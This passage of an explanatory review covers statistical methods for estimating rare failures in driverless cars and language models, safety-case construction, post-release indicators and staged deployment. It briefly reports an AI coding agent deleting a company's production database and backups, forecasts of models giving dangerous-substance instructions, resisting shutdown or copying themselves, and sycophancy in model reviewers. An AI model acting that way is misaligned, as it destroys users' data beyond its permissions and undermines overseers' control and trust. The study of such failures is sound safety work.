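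Setting the weights also requires knowing how often dangerous conditions arise in real traffic. If emergency stops actually happen once in 1,000 runs, the true braking risk is ten times the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the mistake. DNV uses its weighted results to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability, at a confidence level such as 99.9%, but states that the bound holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are good enough. In its case studies of a car's cruise control and a small drone, the bounds were tighter than those from plain testing.

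### Learning where the danger lies

In the braking example, the tester knew in advance what was dangerous, but with several cars on the road, a program usually has to find this out. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues made an early attempt to do this for a complete driving system. They simulated two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, with five other cars around the one under test. Neural networks trained on recordings of highway traffic drove the other cars. The researchers counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a set threshold.

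The search, called the cross-entropy method, simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous 1% or so, shifts the sampling towards runs like those, and repeats. The sampling shifted towards runs in which other cars boxed in the car under test and the traffic behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For the rarest event, 100,000 runs from the search gave an estimate of 20 per million, with a standard error of 9. Plain sampling gave the same estimate from 100,000 runs, with a standard error of 14, and an estimate of 12 per million from 1.3 million runs, with a standard error of 3.

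These gains are modest, and they don't count the 500,000 runs used in the search. For a more common event, the steered estimate was 1,080 per million, compared with 1,330 from the large plain sample, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The gap might be due to chance, but the steered estimate would also be too low if the search had missed a way for danger to arise.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) achieved much larger gains by training the surrounding traffic to be dangerous only occasionally. The simulated cars behave like recorded human drivers nearly all the time. At selected moments, a trained neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. Because most decisions stay ordinary, the weights do not multiply to extreme values over a long drive.

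Training such a network is hard because nearly all of the data come from moments when nothing could go wrong. The researchers deleted those moments and joined up the rest, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one training task. The next table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Learned adversarial traffic | Reduction |
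|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400-fold |
| Real car on a highway test track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
| Real car on an urban test track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

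The figures for ordinary traffic on the test tracks, including the 25 million laps, are calculated rather than measured. For the two-lane highway, however, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million ordinary tests as a check. The steered tests gave the same crash rate, within the precision of the experiment, and similar proportions of each crash type. This agreement is better evidence for the method than its speed is, because a biased method can also be fast.

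The highway figures also show how much uneven weights reduce the savings in tests. The adversarial traffic caused a crash in one test out of 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary traffic. Crashes were therefore 20,000 times more frequent, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold. Plain testing reaches the required precision after about 30 crashes, whereas the steered tests needed about 290, because some crashes counted for much more than others. In another version of the training, the traffic caused more and more crashes as it learned, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Judging the method by the number of crashes would therefore have favored the worse version.

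### Splitting, stress testing and generated edge cases

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event in stages, without changing how the traffic behaves. Testers run a batch of simulations and keep the runs that come closest to a crash. They restart copies of each from its most dangerous point, with fresh random behaviour. They then repeat the process, requiring runs to come closer to a crash each time. The failure probability is the product of the proportions of runs that pass each stage.

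For a one-in-a-million crash, the testers might set six levels, spaced so that a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level. With 1,000 runs per level, they need 6,000 runs in all. Under ideal conditions the standard error is about 23%, and plain testing would need around 19 million runs to match it.

The method depends on a score that measures how close a run is to failure. Time to collision can do this for a car that brakes too late, but it works badly for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, because the run looks safe until the person steps out, and testers may have discarded it by then. Some failures have no natural score. Yang and colleagues give the example of a software agent that deletes important data, where testers can tell whether the deletion happened but not how close the agent came to it beforehand.

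Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. A learning program controls the surroundings and receives a reward when the system crashes, minus a penalty for making other road users behave improbably. This produces one or a few crashes for engineers to study. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the rate adds up the probabilities of all routes to failure, and the reward doesn't encourage the program to look for other routes once it has found a likely one.

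Feng and colleagues also trained traffic purely to cause crashes, without the penalty. In one result, three cars worked together to surround the car under test. Such a crash may reveal a weakness in the car, but it is little help in estimating the risk to passengers unless somebody also works out how often drivers would surround a car this way.

These searches can only vary what the testers have put into the simulator. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to widen the range of scenarios. One model writes scenarios from the system's requirements and a description of its surroundings, and another critiques their realism. A simulator runs the revised scenarios, and the first model then varies those that caused trouble or tries something new. The process runs on a laptop, and the researchers report that it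 finds hazards at a higher rate than the baseline methods.

This partly answers the objection that simulation misses whatever nobody thought to model. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for unknown dangerous scenarios, and a language model trained on a wide range of text may suggest some that the engineers would not. But nobody knows how often an invented scenario occurs on real roads, so the number of failures found this way can't be converted into a failure rate. Importance sampling and splitting are the only methods described so far that estimate one.

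### Events as rare as one in a billion

The best recent result concerns language models. If a billion people use AI agents, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per use will happen regularly. Yang and colleagues estimate such probabilities by adjusting a model's parameters until the failure becomes common, sampling from the altered model, and correcting the estimate with importance weights. During training, they penalise the altered model for differing more than necessary from the original, so that it does not produce the failure in only one unusual way.

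To check its estimates, the team needed rare events whose true probability it could calculate, so most of its tests estimate the probability that a particular word or word fragment appears in the output. In 50-token outputs from the small model GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. Including training, the method used roughly 950 times less compute than plain sampling.

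The computation needed for training makes the method a poor choice for more common events. For three words appearing in a set order, with a probability of 0.26%, it took about 59 times as much computation as plain sampling. It began to save computation only when the probability fell to somewhere between one in 10,000 and three in 100,000. It also had more trouble with events that can happen in several ways. For three words in any order, it reduced total computation by a factor of about 11 at most.

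A real failure, such as the deletion of a database, is much more complex than the appearance of a word, and somebody has to supply a training signal that points towards every important way it can happen. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, even if many runs that include the command do no harm. If the signal is too narrow, it leaves out part of the risk, though making it too broad wastes samples. The standard diagnostic, which checks how evenly the observed weights are spread, can give a good result even when the samples have missed an entire route to failure.

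### Extrapolating from near-failures

Testers who have seen no failures may still have seen near-failures, which they can use to estimate how often failures would occur. For example, they might record the hardest braking needed in each hour of driving and use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how often it would exceed what the brakes can deliver. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the bulk of the data looks like. An analyst can fit one of these to the worst observations and extrapolate to events that nobody has seen.

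*K* measurements cannot bound events much rarer than one in *K* without an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no such assumption. It ranks the measurements from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up, as the bound. The next measurement will fall within that bound with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. With 999 hours of braking data and a *δ* of one in 1,000, the bound is the hardest braking observed. With a *δ* of one in 10,000, the position is 1,000, which is beyond the last measurement, so the bound is infinite.

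*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to AI models. A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before it receives billions from the public. For each test query, the researchers measured the model's probability *p* of giving a particular harmful answer. This probability can be informative even if the model refused every time they asked. They converted it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst query in a much larger set.

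Suppose the worst 1% of test queries have a probability *p* of at least one in a million, and the worst 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. As the queries become ten times rarer, −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If that pattern continues, two more tenfold steps bring it to 4.1. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore about 1.7%, even if none of the 1,000 tested queries came close to that.

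In the main experiment, the queries were requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. That share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

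The method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. On these questions, its worst-case forecasts differed from the true probability by an average of 5 percentage points.

Forecasts this rough can still warn a developer that a failure is likely after release, but they are much weaker evidence that one will not happen. Jones and colleagues tested increases in scale of at most a thousandfold. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, which is a far longer extrapolation. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries in response to what works.

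A car's near-failures predict its crashes only if the two have similar causes. A car that brakes slightly late will have many close calls, but one that fails to detect people in yellow clothing may have none, because it does not brake for them at all.

### How far a simulator can stand in for the road

Most of these methods assume that the simulator behaves like the real world. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published an unusually thorough check of this assumption in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They simulated the University of Michigan's test track and filled it with virtual human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The simulation also closely reproduced Ann Arbor's mix of crash types and locations.

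The team then tested Autoware, a free driving system that many researchers use. In about 3,500 laps it had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, a thousand times the human rate. Measuring such a high rate hardly requires rare-event methods, so the result is weak evidence of how well the approach would measure a good driverless car. The test was still useful for finding faults. At a small roundabout, for example, Autoware sometimes got stuck after steering around a car that was edging in, but only when the two cars were in a very particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

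Basic tests also revealed many failures. Autoware passed only 6 of 14 tests of ordinary driving skills, and it hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed outside a crosswalk. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Testers who look only for unusual situations could therefore miss most crashes.

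Matching the human crash rate shows that the virtual drivers treat each other realistically, but not that real people would behave the same way around a driverless car. The highway recordings that O'Kelly and colleagues used contained no information about that. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticizes how existing simulations of dangerous traffic represent road users' behavior, vehicle motion, and the frequency of each situation. It proposes using records of real crashes to guide the simulated traffic.

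Sensors are another gap, because Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact position of every other road user. Their crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by failing to detect one. The earlier experiments by Feng and colleagues covered road layout and moving objects, two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a driving scene. The four layers they left out include weather and temporary changes such as roadworks. A simulator with those limits could not have predicted the incident in which a robotaxi drove into wet concrete, whatever sampling method it used.

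Defenders of simulation can reply that a flawed simulator is still good at finding failures. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their search can identify dangerous situations efficiently even if the model of ordinary traffic is wrong, and Hodge and colleagues cite work in which crude simulators exposed faults in a robot's navigation. Engineers can also try to reproduce a simulated crash on a track. Liu and colleagues did this with a real car in virtual traffic and saw crashes consistent with the simulated ones. A low estimated crash rate can't be checked this way, so a developer who uses one to argue for release has to show separately that the simulator is valid.

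### What simulation saves and what validation adds

In the two-lane highway experiment, the 190 million ordinary tests of 400 metres come to about 47 million miles, which would cost $94 million on real roads at the $2 a mile assumed earlier for test driving. The 91,000 steered tests come to about 23,000 miles, or $45,000 at the same price on a test track. Computing costs even less. Liu and colleagues' test of Autoware took about 936 hours on rented servers, which would cost roughly $1,400 at an assumed $1.50 an hour, if 936 hours is the total for all the machines. None of these sums includes building the simulator or collecting the traffic data.

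Validating the simulator could use up most of the saving. To confirm on real roads that the simulated crash rate is right to within 30%, a developer would have to drive the same 47 million miles. It would be cheaper to check the rate of a more common event, such as near-collisions. If these happen a thousand times as often as crashes, the check would take 47,000 miles and cost $94,000. The developer would then have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for near-collisions is also accurate for crashes, which is the same assumption that makes extrapolation from near-failures risky.

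Testing costs less per software version when the developer can reuse the simulator. Testing ten versions separately on the road would cost $940 million. Validating the simulator once by the most expensive method and then running all ten versions in it would cost little more than $94 million. This works only if the simulator remains accurate for versions that fail in new ways. Moving to another city would also require new traffic data and at least some new validation.

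## Arguing that the system is safe and having the argument reviewed

No developer can drive enough miles before release to see the rarest failures, simulators omit whatever nobody modelled, and track trials cover only the situations testers thought to stage. Together, the three methods cover more. Track trials can confirm that the simulated brakes behave like real ones, the simulator can then repeat a dangerous stop thousands of times, and road data can show how often drivers have to make one. A safety case is needed to explain how this evidence fits together and what it establishes as a whole.

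In *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) point out that aircraft manufacturers rely on a combination of thorough testing, good engineering and a safety culture, rather than flying a new design for billions of hours to measure its crash rate before it enters service. For driverless cars, they would add feedback from the road, because machine learning leaves gaps that only real traffic exposes. They would ask four questions before release. The first, whether the car is as safe as anyone can practicably measure, is the only one that is a matter of measurement. The others are whether the engineering was rigorous, whether the company learns from experience, and whether its safety culture is transparent.

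A written argument also gives outsiders something specific to criticize. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, traces the UK practice of writing these arguments to a 1974 law that set safety goals instead of detailed rules, and to the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Offshore operators must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under the older approach, an operator could follow every rule without considering whether the rules covered the dangers of its own platform.

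### A safety case for one tail event

Koopman gives a small example of the structure. The claim that a car avoids pedestrians is supported by three sub-claims: the car detects them, it manoeuvres around those it detects, and it stops if it can't. Each sub-claim needs its own evidence.

The same pattern works for a driverless car that comes upon an active emergency scene, such as a house fire with hoses across the road. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles a year and meets such a scene every 10,000 miles, or 5,000 times a year. A harmful entry is one in which a car drives into the scene and delays the crews or hurts someone. The operator's top claim is that this happens no more than once in 5,000 encounters, or about once a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

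To show this directly with 95% confidence, the operator would need 15,000 encounters without a harmful entry, which is three years of driving by the whole fleet. Instead, it divides the claim into three parts:

| Sub-claim | Failure rate claimed | Evidence | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the scene in time | 1 in 500 | Recorded scenes replayed through the car's software; track trials with fire engines | 1,500 |
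| Having recognised it, the car stops or turns away | 1 in 1,000 | Simulation | 3,000 |
| If the car enters anyway, remote staff or fire crews move it before it does harm | 1 in 20 | Drills | 60 |

A harmful entry happens only if the car misses or mishandles the scene and the recovery also fails. The rate is therefore (1/500 + 1/1,000) × 1/20, or about one in 6,700, which meets the target. This takes 4,560 trials, none of which puts the public at risk. However, if we have 95% confidence in each of the three claims, we can only be sure of at least 85% confidence that all three are true. Raising that to 95% takes about 6,200 trials, still less than half the number the direct test would need.

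Much of the appeal of arguing from several kinds of evidence is that claims about fairly common events, which are cheap to test, can be combined into a claim about a rare one. The multiplication is valid only if recovery works as well in the scenes that the car misreads as it did in the drills. Strigini's doubts about calculating the benefit of a safety monitor, which concerned how far two sets of failures overlap, apply here too.

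### Doubts that could defeat the case

A defeater is anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in the safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log of a car driving past a fire engine into a scene. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. If all the recorded scenes were filmed in daylight, the claim about recognition might still be true at night, but the recordings would not support it.

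The recovery claim has a serious defeater. A major fire or a power cut can overload the mobile network that remote staff use to move the cars, and major incidents may also confuse the cars most. If recovery fails half the time when a car misreads a scene, the rate rises to one in about 670, or seven or eight harmful entries a year. The operator could give fire crews a way to move the cars by hand, then repeat the drills with the network switched off. If recovery again fails no more than once in 20 times, the original calculation holds.

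Another defeater cannot be fixed. Suppose one scene in 1,000 has no flashing lights, cones or uniforms for the car to recognise. This adds another 1/1,000 to the chance of driving in and raises the rate of harmful entries to exactly one in 5,000, which leaves no margin. The operator may accept this as residual risk, but should record who accepted it and why. A reviewer can then ask where the figure of one in 1,000 came from.

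Some defeaters concern the tests themselves. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, warn that a car may pass a test by luck, for example if a partly random route planner chooses a path that misses the pedestrian. A car may also have learned to use shirt colour to predict whether people will step into the road, because of an accidental pattern in its training data. Testers who don't know this have no reason to vary the shirts. Koopman, Kane and Black also object to teams that dismiss a hazard as "unrealistic" without data. Lightning does strike moving vehicles, for instance, so a safety case has to consider it even if the car need not keep driving afterwards.

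### How standards and methods treat the tail

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. ISO (2022) attributes them to a "functional insufficiency", meaning that either the specification is incomplete or the sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. A car that misses a fire scene because smoke hides the flashing lights may be working as designed.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to find the unknown hazardous scenarios and then make the known ones safe. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers first set criteria for acceptable residual risk, search for insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and plan tests. They then have to show that the risk from unknown scenarios also meets the criteria, and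 monitor the cars after release to check whether their risk estimate was accurate.

ISO 21448 distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which defines when risk is no longer unreasonable, from the validation target, a value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. In the emergency example, the criterion is one harmful entry in 5,000 encounters, and the target for a direct test would be 15,000 encounters without a harmful entry. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports that earlier work on such targets has not examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. For example, if 5% of fire scenes are smoky and a car misses one in 30 of those but none of the others, its overall miss rate is one in 600, which meets the claimed one in 500 despite the much higher rate in smoke. A second edition of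 the standard was at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

UL 4600 addresses rare failures by trying to stop developers from forgetting things. Much of the 291-page current edition (UL, 2023) consists of "prompt elements", which are topics for the safety case to address. Some are mandatory, some are recommended, and some describe pitfalls. But according to Underwriters Laboratories, the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Koopman and Widen point out that whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means and then show that the vehicle meets the definition. If one operator chose a limit of one harmful entry in 5,000 encounters and another chose one in 500, a regulator who knew only that both had followed UL 4600 could not tell which had the stricter limit.

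Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed Assurance 2.0, a method for building the argument. They wrote that people saw traditional assurance as slow, costly and an obstacle to innovation, and they proposed to improve it by making it more rigorous. They want the steps of the argument to be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. To meet this standard, the emergency example needs two more claims, known as side claims: that recovery works just as well in the scenes the car misreads, and that there is no other way for the car to do harm at a scene. Writing them down shows reviewers which assumptions they should challenge first.

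The method allows five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim exact, as when "safe around fire crews" becomes "no more than one harmful entry in 5,000 encounters".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation combines numbers, such as the three failure rates.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a simulated car in place of a real one.
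- Evidence incorporation connects a test result to the claim it supports.

The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which Stroud defines as a state in which no credible doubt or new evidence could change the decision. That is very hard to reach if the tail is heavy, because the next surprise might well change the decision. Supporters of the method also resist summing up a case in one probability, which is what conservative Bayesian inference produces. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

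### A numerical target and a stopping rule

Since the standards don't specify an acceptable level of risk, a developer has to decide how much safety work is enough. One solution is to put two claims directly below the top claim in the safety argument. The first is that the failure rate is below a fixed limit, at a stated level of confidence. The second is that the developer kept adding safety measures as long as the reduction in risk justified their cost.

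A safety argument needs to show both that the system meets the limit on risk and that the developer has made every reasonably priced improvement. A detector that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build for a reasonable price and still be far too dangerous to use. A developer who has met the limit might still ignore a cheap improvement that would save lives.

Suppose successive batches of training data, all costing the same, reduce the share of emergency scenes that a car misses from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.3%, then to 0.29%. Under the cost-benefit rule, the developer should stop buying that kind of data. But the share missed is still above the example's limit of 0.2%, so the car is not ready. The developer has to try something else, such as adding a microphone that detects sirens, or keep the car away from emergency scenes.

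The two claims also need different evidence. Records of diminishing returns during development support the stopping rule. The numerical claim requires test data that the engineers did not use to build or tune the system, sometimes a lot of it. If the limit is one error in 10,000 cases, and the chance of wrongly approving a system at that limit must be no more than 0.01%, the formula for failure-free tests gives about 92,000 cases without an error.

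### Checking the claims after release

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the safety case against experience, using safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and someone has to repair the argument. Ride smoothness, for example, is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

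Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count earlier signs of trouble, such as one sensor failing to detect pedestrians that the others detected. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the standard does not accept relying on lagging indicators alone.

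In the emergency example, the fleet meets 1,250 scenes in three months and should miss two or three of the recognisable ones. An alarm set at eight misses would then sound less than 1% of the time. If a software update makes the fleet miss ten times as many scenes, or about 25, the alarm is practically certain to sound. But there is about a one-in-four chance of no harmful entry in the same three months, so an operator that counted only harmful entries could easily fail to notice the change. The leading indicator works only if the operator finds out about the misses. A car that fails to recognise a scene will not report it, so the operator might have to compare the cars' routes with the fire department's dispatch records.

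A single incident doesn't always falsify a claim. Koopman and Kane consider a safety case that allows for one incident of some kind in 100 million kilometres. The first such incident might be the one allowed for or the start of a trend, and only data from the whole fleet can distinguish the two. When a claim fails, Ratiu and colleagues suggest responses that range from slower driving to closing off certain areas or, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet.

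They also list eleven ways in which relying on indicators could fail. For example, a claim can be false while its indicator looks normal, the warning may come too late, and perhaps no set of indicators can cover an environment as open as a city. As a partial remedy, they propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a serious accident happens without a warning from any lower-level indicator, the operator knows that its set of indicators has a gap.

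### Systems that nobody fully specified

Safety cases were developed for machines that engineers had specified in detail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways generative AI differs. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so developers often argue that the model is no worse than an existing system that nobody formally certified. When a company builds a product on another firm's model, that model may change without notice, which undermines any evidence about the old version.

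Stroud reports an incident from April 2026 in which, according to the founder of the company PocketOS, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and all the volume-level backups with a single command. When asked to explain, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A safety argument based on tests showing that the agent could state the rules might therefore have seemed plausible, but those tests would have been poor evidence that it would follow them.

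A claim that the agent has no permission to delete backups would have been much stronger. Engineers can check permissions without predicting the model's behaviour, and the check remains valid when the model changes. Lee and colleagues classify claims about such limits separately from claims about what a model is capable of. The difference is important for tail events because a well-enforced limit holds in situations that nobody tested, whereas a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous depends on testers having tried hard enough to make it do so. But a car needs permission to steer and accelerate, so such limits cover much less of the risk on roads.

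### How well reviewers find the flaws

How far a safety argument can be trusted depends on how well its reviewers challenge it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may check how it is presented instead of whether it holds. They also usually know less about the system than its developers, who may not realise how much they have left unexplained.

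Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help with this review. Four models reviewed four assurance cases, including a safety case for an infusion pump and a case for part of Baidu's Apollo driving system. The study used three prompt styles, four review criteria and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. Some reviews identified real weaknesses. For example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the pump's safety case included no evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with, and that the Apollo case used the same operating logs to support two different claims.

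The models also made mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that a claim about underdosing had no support. All four models sometimes invented things, and they did not consistently notice parts of an argument that were marked as unfinished. They gave the cases similar scores on average, but their agreement on individual ratings was about the level expected by chance (between −0.16 and 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

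Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so we can infer little from these error rates about what AI can do now. Other limits of the experiment matter more. The models wrongly criticised references to documents they had not been given, a problem that better access would solve. An assessor rated how coherent, informative and useful the reviews were, but the study did not measure how many missing hazards the reviews found. Stroud also lists sycophancy among the failings of language models, and a reviewer that tends to agree with the developer is of little use for finding defeaters.

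Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers and found that teams are inconsistent in how they record defeaters (doubts about a safety argument), which makes it possible to game an audit. They designed a standard card that records 16 things about each doubt, including how someone discovered it, what expertise that person had, why the team dismissed it and what risk remained. Keeping the dismissed doubts seems especially useful for tail events, because a reason that looked sound for a test fleet of ten cars may not be sound for 5,000. The researchers have applied the cards to two case studies but have not yet tested whether they help other people.

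Stroud explains that the UK nuclear industry guards against a shared blind spot by requiring two separate lines of argument. One examines how well the manufacturer developed the system, and the other consists of checks by people independent of the manufacturer. The same technique can't count towards both.

### What the law asks for

In Great Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle legally counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it. The vehicle has to be able to drive itself safely and legally, and the government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes caused by drunk and distracted drivers. The Act leaves much of what applicants must provide to be set out in regulations. In 2025, ministers planned to have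 the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

The US has no comparable approval step, because manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. In early 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require developers of driverless vehicles to prepare a safety case.

### A convincing document with a hazard missing

The main objection to relying on safety cases is that a thorough, persuasive one can still omit the hazard that matters. The people who write a safety case set out to show that the system is safe, so they are prone to confirmation bias. For example, a team that wants to show that a car recognises emergency scenes will tend to collect scenes that its members see as emergencies. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that developers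 sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made. They support Assurance 2.0 but acknowledge that it still has trouble with confirmation bias and measuring confidence.

A hazard that the argument may have omitted can add more to the expected rate of harm than all the hazards it covers. Suppose a reviewer accepts the operator's figure of one harmful entry in 5,000 encounters but thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument omits a hazard that does harm once in 100 encounters. The expected rate is then 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0012, which is six times the target. More trials of the three listed sub-claims would not reduce the 0.001 that comes from the possible omission.

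Defenders of safety cases can reply that Assurance 2.0 makes the search for counterarguments part of the work, and that UL 4600's prompts bring up topics a team might prefer to avoid. Chen and colleagues propose going through each stage of a vehicle's life under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. In the emergency example, "people" might lead someone to ask whether a volunteer fire crew knows how to move the car, and "environment" might lead them to consider smoke. These techniques probably find many omissions, but people can still miss a hazard that fits under one of the headings. Independent reviewers help less if they trained in the same field and read the same standards as the developers.

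The better reply is that critics are comparing the safety case with a measurement that nobody can make before release. An undocumented decision would rest on the same assumptions, but outsiders couldn't examine them. Operating experience can also correct the worst omissions fairly quickly. If the overlooked hazard does harm once in 100 encounters, about three weeks of driving by the example fleet (300 encounters) without harm would reduce the reviewer's suspicion from 10% to about 0.5%. For a hazard that does harm once in 1,000 encounters, the same reduction would take about seven months. If the suspicion is correct, though, the operator will probably find out because a car has harmed someone.

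## Releasing in stages and learning from operation

Supporters of staged release argue that some hazards will be discovered only in public use, and that waiting for proof leads to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads, and if driverless cars would prevent some of those deaths, more people will die the longer the cars are delayed. The Mercatus Center, a US policy research centre, told regulators that the time it takes to reach zero deaths matters as much as the goal itself.

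A regulator who insists on proof from road miles before allowing release could wait indefinitely, because only a fleet in service is likely to drive enough miles.

### Counting the lives lost by waiting

The best-known estimate of how delaying driverless cars affects road deaths is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. It compares releasing the cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves (2017) describe the underlying model in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user chooses how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when and how widely people adopt driverless cars, how safe those cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model uses these assumptions to calculate annual deaths with and without driverless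 cars. It doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 different futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | nearly perfect |
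| Later improvement | about 90% better by 2035 | little left to make |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Over the long term, early release saved at least as many lives in every future they examined, and sometimes over half a million more. Waiting came close only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which the report considers implausible because driving software learns from experience on the road. (Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND states that he had no influence on the work.)

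### Which assumption reverses the answer

A much simpler calculation shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans did all the driving. If driverless cars cover a share *s* of all miles and their death rate per mile is lower by a fraction *g*, they prevent 40,000 × *s* × *g* deaths that year.

On the early path, cars go on sale now at 10% safer and improve steadily to 90% safer in year 15. Their share of miles rises steadily to 80% in year 40 and stays there. On the late path, cars go on sale in year 20 at 90% safer, and their share reaches 80% in year 50. Over 50 years, the early path saves 840,000 lives and the late path 432,000, almost the same ratio as in RAND's two scenarios. The early path saves only about 2,800 of its 840,000 lives in the first five years, so nearly all the benefit comes from having many good cars on the road sooner.

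| Path | Lives saved in 50 years |
|---|---|
| Release now at 10% safer, improving to 90% by year 15 | 840,000 |
| Release in year 20 at 90% safer | 432,000 |
| Release in year 5 at 90% safer, reaching 80% of miles 30 years later | 864,000 |
| The same, but reaching 80% of miles 40 years later | 720,000 |
| Release now at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 96,000 |

Waiting is better than releasing early if developers can make the cars nearly perfect within about six years without mass release, and if buyers then adopt the safer cars faster. If the early cars never improve, waiting is better only if their presence somehow keeps better cars off the market. Otherwise, regulators could release the mediocre car now and the good one in year 20.

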